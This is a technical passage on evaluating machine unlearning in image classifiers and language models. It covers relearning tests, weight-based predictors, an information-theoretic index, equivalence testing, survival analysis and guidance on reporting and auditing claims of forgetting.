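A model that has lost most of its abilities may fail to relearn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* shows how easily this can be mistaken for forgetting. It reports relearning results for 11 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each made with a different method for unlearning the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests.

TRIAGE also measures how much unlearning changed each model. Like SSD, it rates each weight by its average squared gradient, here over a set of texts. It then calculates the difference between the original and unlearned models' ratings as a percentage of the original ratings.

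| Unlearning methods | Change on forget texts | Change on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

ATU, RSV and Obliviate had barely changed the model, so it had almost no accuracy to regain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA had ruined it. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose roughly a hundredfold to a thousandfold on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The ruined models also lost well over half their accuracy on related subjects they were supposed to remember. A tester who looked only at regained accuracy could have mistaken all six models for successes.

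Across the 11 models, those with a larger change on the forget texts tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). Without the three ruined models, the Pearson correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.028) and the rank correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.062).

Eight models are too few to measure the correlation of 0.76 well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.95. Five of the models changed by 6.1% to 7.6% and the other three hardly changed, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between these two groups. All the results also come from one language model, one benchmark and one relearning budget.

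A tester can separate damage from forgetting by having the same model learn new material of the same kind and difficulty. Zhou made this comparison with invented facts, and Xiao and colleagues made it with a class the network had never seen. Ebbinghaus's savings formula then gives the share of learning time the model saves on the forgotten material, as in this invented example.

| Model | Steps to learn forgotten facts | Steps to learn new facts | Savings |
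| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Damaged model without the information | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Damaged model with the information | 60 | 100 | 0.4 |

Both damaged models take three times as long as the reference to learn the forgotten facts. Only the comparison with new facts shows that one of them still has useful information.

### Information that training cannot reach

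A model can also relearn slowly because the information is in weights that receive little or no gradient. Take a unit that outputs max(0, w · x + b), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is the bias, a single number. Suppose w · x is 3 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else, and b is 0, so the unit detects dogs. If an unlearning method changes b to −10, the unit outputs zero for every picture.

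Its gradient is then also zero, so training on dogs doesn't change w or b. The network has to learn to recognise dogs with its other units, which may take as long as it would for a network that had never seen a dog. The relearn time would then match the reference, even though the unlearning method had removed nothing from w and setting b back to 0 would restore the original detector.

Chen and colleagues point out a similar limit on retain-set training. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for a weight is the error at its output times the value of its input. If an input is nonzero on the forgotten data but zero on the retained data, retain-set training can't change the weights attached to it.

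Recovery after training on the retain set alone is strong evidence that the model still held the information, but failure to recover is only weak evidence of removal. For example, an unlearning method could reverse the sign of weights whose inputs are inactive on the retain set. Retain-set training would leave those weights reversed, yet reversing them again would restore all the information. Adding forgotten examples to the relearning data activates those inputs and lets the weights change, but it also supplies some of the answers, so the tester needs a reference for comparison.

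### Predicting resistance from the weights

Because relearning tests take a lot of computation, researchers have looked for properties of the weights that predict the result. The simplest is the distance between the original and unlearned models, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks further from the original generally resisted relearning better. Networks unlearned with SCRUB, random labels or circuit breakers had moved only a little from the original, and they recovered almost completely.

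They also examined linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on a straight line between two others. With θ for the full list of a model's weights, these are

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_unlearned,

with t running from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way along, no barrier of high loss separates the two models. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original network and the SCRUB network. They did find one between the original and the retrained reference, although both had started from the same random weights.

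Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than the presence of a barrier did. One of the paper's methods is designed to create a barrier, and it did, but it left the network fairly close to the original. On CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than the paper's two methods that moved the weights furthest.

However, a large distance doesn't show that a method removed anything. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it, as described earlier, can move a model a long way without changing any of its answers. Adding random noise also moves a model far from the original and can ruin it.

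Chen and colleagues therefore propose a score that depends on which weights changed, the forget-retain alignment gap. Let f and r be the strength of a weight's input on the forget and retain data. The weight's importance to each set is

F = |W| · f / r  and  R = |W| · r / f,

where W is the original weight. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) With D for the squared changes to all the weights, the gap is

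cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern, whatever their size.

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The input to the first has strength 4 on the forget data and 1 on the retain data, and the input to the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.998 − 0.062 = 0.94, while changing both equally gives a gap of 0, however large the changes.

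The next table compares the two predictors for the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on TOFU. The last column shows how much extraction strength rose during relearning, averaged over three sizes of forget set and three kinds of relearning data. Selective pruning removes whole units that are more active on the forget data. (A difference between two such cosines can't exceed 1, so the published gaps must be on a different scale.)

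| Method | Weight distance | Alignment gap | Average rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.193 |
| FRP, sparing retained knowledge | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.058 |
| FRP, without that restriction | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.029 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.079 |

Both predictors separate the methods that set weights to zero from those that adjust all the weights slightly. Distance wrongly ranks selective pruning first, while the alignment gap correctly ranks both versions of FRP above it. The version of FRP with the smallest rise had also lost the most utility, so damage may explain part of its resistance to relearning. The other version had about the same utility as selective pruning, and its advantage over that method was only 0.021.

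Chen and colleagues then compared the predictors across 30 models that had kept most of their abilities, this time with relearning on the forget and retain sets together. The rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. FRP follows the same principle as the alignment gap, so they repeated the calculation without the FRP models to check that the result wasn't circular. Across the remaining 24 models, the correlations were −0.74 for the alignment gap and −0.10 for distance.

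The alignment gap is clearly the better predictor in these experiments, but the 30 models come from only five unlearning methods. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it also ranks the four methods that adjust all the weights poorly. RMU had the largest gap of the four, yet it recovered the most. Even a good predictor shares the weakness of the test it predicts, because a high score may mean that the information is merely hard to reach.

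### The Information Difference Index

A tester can also look for residual information in a model's features without retraining the model. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* proposes a score for this. Like Gao and colleagues' work, it includes an experiment that changed only a network's last layer. The change took 6.2 seconds and beat five established unlearning methods on a membership-inference test.

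Probes trained on 2% of the training data identified the forgotten class more than 82% of the time from the features of models unlearned with random labels, SALUN or Bad Teacher, but at most 41% of the time from the reference model's features.

The Information Difference Index turns this kind of comparison into a score. Let Y be 1 if a picture belongs to the forgotten class and 0 if it doesn't, and let I be the mutual information between Y and the features at some layer. Adding over layers,

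IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_reference) / Σ (I_original − I_reference).

If the totals are 0.8 for the original, 0.3 for the reference and 0.55 for the unlearned model, the index is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. An index of 1 means the unlearned model's features contain as much information about the forgotten class as the original's, and 0 means they contain as much as the reference's. A negative index means they contain less than the reference's.

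The method estimates the mutual information at a layer by freezing the network up to that layer and training the remaining layers from random weights to distinguish the forgotten class from the others. The whole calculation takes 40 to 50 minutes for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

For one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, the index was 0.83 after unlearning with random labels, 0.94 with SALUN and 0.33 with gradient ascent. The scores varied little over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.027. SCRUB scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10, which is almost ideal, but 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A good score on one dataset therefore may not carry over to another.

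A low score can also come from damage to the network. One method retrained the last ten layers of an ImageNet network and scored −0.05, but the network's accuracy on the retained images was 71.8%, compared with 88.8% for the reference. A network with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10. The formula also adds the differences over layers, so extra information in one layer can cancel out missing information in another.

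If there is no retrained reference, another unlearned model can take its place, but a score of 0 then means only that the two models' features reveal the same amount. The index would also miss the dog detector with the lowered bias, because that unit outputs zero for every picture and its features reveal nothing. The index and a relearning test can therefore both miss information that is still in the weights.

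### Training a model to pass the test

Relearn time is better evidence of removal when the unlearning method was not designed to increase it. A method that trains the model to relearn slowly may work by removing the information or by leaving it in place but making it harder for training to recover.

Suppose that half of all unlearned models have really lost the information. Suppose also that 90% of those relearn slowly, but only 10% of the models that still have it do. A model that relearns slowly then has a 90% chance of having lost the information. Now suppose that researchers train for slow relearning, and that 70% of the models that still have the information become slow too. The chance falls to

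0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

The models' relearn times may look better than before, but a long relearn time is now much weaker evidence of removal.

Resistance produced in this way may not carry over to other settings. Tran and Woo designed their method to increase convergence delay, but their image generators relearned slightly faster with it. Siddiqui and colleagues tested TAR, which trains language models to withstand simulated relearning. It added no resistance when they applied it to image classifiers after another unlearning method.

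One of Siddiqui and colleagues' own methods directly maximises the distance from the original weights. It was among the most resistant to relearning on ResNet-18, but they report that relearning became easy on the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings. For a method like this, a large weight distance is not independent evidence of forgetting, because the method is designed to produce it.

A tester can restore some of the evidence by using conditions the method was not designed for, such as a different optimiser, different relearning data or a probe of the features. This works best if the method's developers did not know the conditions in advance.

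Training for slow relearning is reasonable if the aim is to make a released model hard to retrain, because a long relearn time is then the goal itself. The developers can report how much relearning the model withstood and under which settings, but they need other evidence to claim that the information is gone.

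## Reporting a claim of forgetting so that it can be reproduced

Even a well-run relearning test can lead to a false claim if the researchers leave out a threshold, a seed, a setting or an unfinished run. In each of these invented cases, an unlearned model appears to relearn about as slowly as the retrained reference in the published result, but not in the full result. All numbers are in steps.

| Omission | Published result | Full result |
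| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold | Unlearned 19, reference 20 | Those times are for a loss of 1.0. At 0.1, they are 30 and 60. |
| Four of five training seeds | Unlearned 41, reference 40 | With the other seeds, unlearned models take 12 to 15 and references 38 to 43. |
| One of two learning rates | Unlearned 50, reference 52 | At the higher rate, they take 6 and 25. |
| Censored runs | Unlearned 33, reference 32.5 on average | Three of the five references had not recovered after 100. |

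Dropping the three censored runs removed the slowest references, so the average covers only the two that recovered. Ausset, Clémençon and Portier (2019) warn in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship* that ignoring censoring can lead to severe underestimates of how long something takes. Recording each censored run as 100 would also make the average too low.

The learning rate used for unlearning can mislead readers in the same way. In a single-seed comparison in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026), most competing methods stopped short of the retrained model's level of privacy leakage at the default rate, but most overshot it at twice that rate or higher. A reader who saw results for only one rate would conclude that these methods forget too little or too much, depending on the rate.

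### Why relearn times from different papers rarely compare

Two relearning tests can look almost identical and still measure different things. Tang and Khanna relearned for 64 steps with AdamW, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and with four examples per batch. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* used the same optimiser, peak learning rate and batch size for five epochs on 50 documents, which is about 65 steps if each document is one example. But TRIAGE trained only a small set of added weights and lowered the learning rate during the run. It also measured accuracy on questions about biology and cybersecurity, while Tang and Khanna measured the probability of answers about invented authors. The two sets of results therefore don't show which unlearning method worked better.

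Most papers differ far more than this, and some leave out essential details, such as the threshold in the 2020 test by Golatkar and colleagues. Dividing each relearn time by that of the paper's own reference removes some differences in scale, but the threshold and learning rate can still change the ratio. The reliable way to compare two methods is to run both in the same test.

### Three different claims

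Researchers often write that a model "resists relearning" without saying what they are comparing it with. They could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Models relearn more slowly after method A than after method B | Paired differences across training seeds |
| Unlearned models relearn like retrained references | An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance |
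| Unlearned models resist recovery under every setting tried | The strongest recovery over all the settings |

A method can beat every competitor and still leave models that relearn in half the time the reference takes. It can also match the reference at one learning rate but not at another.

### Paired comparisons

To compare two unlearning methods, a tester can apply both to the same original models and calculate the difference in relearn time for each model. This removes the variation that both results share because they come from the same original model.

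The earlier example with three training seeds shows how much pairing models by seed can help. The references took 8, 9 and 7 more steps than the unlearned models with the same seeds. If we treat the two groups as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 14 fewer steps for the references to 30 more. If we use the paired differences, it runs from 5.5 to 10.5 more steps.

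Pairing with references helps most when networks with the same seed learn similar features. In *RULER*, original and retrained models with the same seed had an average feature similarity of 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained models with different seeds, although those networks trained without shuffled batches.

Overlapping error bars can hide a consistent paired difference. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared eight procedures on the same 200 deletion requests, and the intervals of several overlapped. The paper rightly concludes that this overlap does not prove the procedures equivalent or rule out paired differences.

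### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a researcher claims that unlearned models relearn like the reference, based on these three pairs.

| Training seed | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 | 40 | −18 |
| 2 | 42 | 44 | −2 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 | −13 |

The unlearned models recovered 11 steps sooner on average, which is a quarter of the reference's time. The differences have a standard deviation of 8.2, so the standard error is 8.2 / √3 = 4.7. A paired t-test gives p = 0.15, which is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 31 steps sooner to 9 steps later, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with unlearned models that relearn in a third of the time. With so few runs, a test can easily find no significant difference even when the unlearning method is bad.

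An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and then has to show that the true average difference lies between −m and m. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST, requires both

(d + m) / (s / √n) > t  and  (m − d) / (s / √n) > t,

where d is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences, n the number of pairs and t the critical value for a one-sided 5% test. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to fit inside the margin. For the three pairs above, t is 2.92 and the interval runs from −25 to 3, so it doesn't fit inside a margin of 5 steps. With ten pairs, an average difference of −1 and a standard deviation of 4, the interval would run from −3.3 to 1.3, which does fit.

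If the true standard deviation of the differences is 8.2, the tester needs about 25 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 steps, even if the true mean difference is zero.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used TOST to check whether SALUN's choice of weights matters. They compared SALUN with a version that picks the same number of weights at random. For each version, they used the network's features to build a classifier from five examples of the forgotten class, then measured how often it recognised other examples of that class. They set the equivalence margin at 5 percentage points in advance and averaged three seeds for each of ten classes.

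| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SALUN | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random choice of weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SALUN and the random version were equivalent (p < 0.001), and both were far from the reference. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison established neither a difference nor equivalence. SALUN's average there was identical to the reference's, but Habbati and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of forgetting. Many CIFAR-100 classes look alike, so even a network that never saw a class can have features that help to recognise it. Results also varied by about 13 points between classes, and they estimate that comparing the versions reliably with this measure would take about 40 classes.

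One reason for the margin was that seeds already caused variation of 3 to 4 points. Noise alone is a poor basis for a margin, because a noisier measure would get a wider margin, making equivalence easier to claim. For relearn times, a better basis is the gap between the reference model and a model known to have kept the information. If they take 44 and 4 steps to relearn it, a margin of 5 steps is an eighth of the gap.

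Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that two models differ. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used TOST to compare language models before and after unlearning, and concluded that equivalence was "rejected" because every p-value was above 0.05. Those p-values mean only that the test did not establish equivalence. On one measure, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin of 0.1.

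### Survival curves for censored runs

Statisticians handle censored runs with a survival curve, which here shows the estimated share of models that have not yet recovered at each step. The standard estimate, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all recovery times up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of models that recover at time i and nᵢ is the number still being followed just before it. *Too much information* (2022) applies the same formula to programs that solve logic problems, some of which were still running at the time limit.

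Suppose five models give relearn times of 20, 30, more than 40, 50 and more than 100 steps. At step 20, one of the five recovers, so the curve falls to 0.8. At step 30, one of the remaining four recovers, so the curve falls to 0.8 · 3/4 = 0.6. A machine failure ends the third run at step 40, which leaves two models in the count. One of them recovers at step 50, and the curve falls to 0.3. The median relearn time is 50 steps, the first time at which the curve is at or below one half. Without the two censored runs, the median would be 30, and every model would appear to have recovered by step 50.

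If every run has the same budget and none ends early, the curve is the share of models that have not yet recovered. If more than half do not recover within the budget, the median relearn time is "more than the budget".

The formula assumes that the reason a run ended is unrelated to how soon the model would have recovered. A tester who stops runs that look hopeless breaks this assumption. The usual error bars also assume independent runs, so ten relearning runs from one original model don't count as runs from ten separate models.

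### The worst case over settings

A claim that a model resists recovery under every setting tried depends on the worst result, not the average. If the model resists relearning at four learning rates but recovers at a fifth, the claim is false. The claim also needs to state a limit on relearning epochs, because Chen and colleagues found that the knowledge returned after enough epochs with every method they tested.

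The worst of many noisy results tends to look worse than it is. To avoid this bias, a tester can use some seeds to find the setting that looks most damaging, then measure that setting again with new seeds. Another setting may still be worse.

A few runs without recovery are weak evidence of resistance. If each run has a 63% chance of recovery, there is still a 5% chance that three runs will all fail to recover. Twenty runs without recovery rule out a chance above 14% with 95% confidence.

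The worst case across examples matters too. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues argue in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that people who ask for deletion care about the worst outcome for themselves, which an average over the forget set can hide. For example, 95 of 100 deleted photographs might take as long to relearn as they do for the reference model, while the other five are relearned in one step.

### Comparing whole distributions

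Two groups of models can have equal average relearn times and still be easy to tell apart, for example if one group varies much more. The formal definition of unlearning concerns the whole distribution, and the organisers of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, in 2023, tried to measure this directly. The 1,121 teams wrote methods to make a network that guesses people's ages from photographs forget some of those people. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring and analyses the leading entries.

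The organisers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the right answer, then looked for a rule that could separate the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Suppose a rule labels a share a of the unlearned models "retrained" by mistake, and a share b of the retrained models "unlearned". Let B be the set of models that the rule labels "retrained". Then U(B) = a and R(B) = 1 − b, and the definition R(B) ≤ e^ε · U(B) + δ gives

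ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − b) / a].

The other half of the definition gives the same formula with a and b exchanged. If a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and δ = 0, the two lower limits on ε are ln(8) = 2.08 and ln(4.5) = 1.50, so ε is at least 2.08. The organisers tried many rules and kept the largest ε for each photograph. A photograph's points halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε. The organisers averaged the points and lowered the score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on retained or test data.

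To save computation, the competition started all 512 unlearning runs from a single original model. Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the analysis with 1,024 models of each kind and 20 estimates per method. Training new models for every estimate takes 20,480 original models and 20,480 retrained ones. The ranking stayed the same when they reused a pool of original models, but starting every run from one model underestimated the score of Fanchuan, one of the entries. Fanchuan adds no noise of its own, so its results probably depended heavily on that model.

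They left the fifth-placed method out of the analysis because they could not reproduce it. They also found that methods with similar forget-set accuracy relative to the reference could have very different scores. The competition did not measure relearn time, but the same design would work with each model's relearn time measured and a rule sought that separates the two sets of times.

Requiring an unlearned model to match a retrained one exactly may be too strict. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) found that a sensitive test could distinguish retrained networks from others retrained on the same data with a different batch size. It proposes testing instead whether unlearned models are closer to the retrained models than to the original ones. Retrained networks passed this test, as did models unlearned with random labels, while those unlearned with fine-tuning, pruning or SSD failed.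 But a model can pass and still relearn much faster than a retrained one. If the original model relearns in 4 steps and the retrained model in 44, an unlearned model that takes 25 is closer to the retrained model, yet relearns in little more than half the time.

### Results that do not carry over

A careful result on one task may not hold on another. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the leading competition entries on a handwriting dataset of the same size, they tried 27 combinations of settings for one of them, Fanchuan, and found none that worked well.

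*MUBox* (2025) tested 23 unlearning methods in six scenarios, using 11 measures. Methods that did well in one scenario or on one measure did not reliably do well on the others. Relearn time was not among the measures, so the study doesn't show how much relearning results would vary. Still, because results differed between scenarios, a paper should name the scenario in its claim, such as forgetting one class of CIFAR-10, unless it has tested others.

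Shared software makes results from different teams easier to compare. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, defines its measures as comparisons with a retrained model.

### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat a relearning test needs the following information.

- The network, the number of original, unlearned and retrained models, and the seeds for each stage. RULER, for example, lists separate seeds for splitting the data, training and unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues also recommend never reusing an unlearning seed, even on a different original model.
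- The exact forget set, retain set and relearning data, and the examples used for scoring.
- The recovery threshold, how and when the researchers chose it, and what counts as crossing it.
- The full relearning curve of every run, as numbers.
- Every relearning setting tried, including those that failed, and how much tuning each unlearning method received.
- Accuracy on retained and test data before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.
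- The number of censored runs in each group, and when and why each one ended.
- The code for training, unlearning, relearning and the statistics, with software versions.

If the forget set contains hazardous knowledge, researchers can restrict access to the data and publish the same test on harmless facts.

### Auditing a claim

Suppose a paper claims that its method makes an image classifier forget a class "as completely as retraining". It reports that the unlearned model relearned the class in 78, 85 and 92 steps and the retrained reference in 88 and 94, with no significant difference (p = 0.37). The learning rate was 0.001.

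An auditor asks the researchers for the missing details. They had set the threshold at 80% accuracy on new photographs of the class and the budget at 100 steps. They had left out a third reference run, which did not reach the threshold within the budget. All the runs started from one unlearned model and one reference model, so only the relearning seed varied. Accuracy on the other classes was 92% before unlearning and 91% after, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain slow relearning.

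The auditor keeps the threshold, raises the budget to 300 steps and trains ten original models, each with a reference that has the same seed. To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, the auditor also relearns copies of the original models in which only the class's row in the last layer is random. Before relearning any unlearned model, the auditor sets the margin at each learning rate to a fifth of the references' average relearn time. All runs recover within the budget. The table gives average relearn times in steps.

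| Learning rate | Last row replaced | Retrained reference | Unlearned | Margin | 90% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 30 | 90 | 84 | ±18 | −13 to 1 |
| 0.003 | 10 | 40 | 22 | ±8 | −22 to −14 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 7 | ±3 | −10 to −6 |

At the paper's learning rate, the interval fits inside the margin, so the unlearned models take about as long to relearn as the references. At the two higher rates, the whole interval lies outside the margin, and the unlearned models relearn in about half the time the references take. They still take longer than the models with only the last row replaced, so the method does more than hide the class in the last layer.

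The auditor rejects the claim that the method forgets as completely as retraining. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, for this class and network, unlearned models relearned about as slowly as retrained ones at a learning rate of 0.001 but much faster at 0.003 and 0.01.
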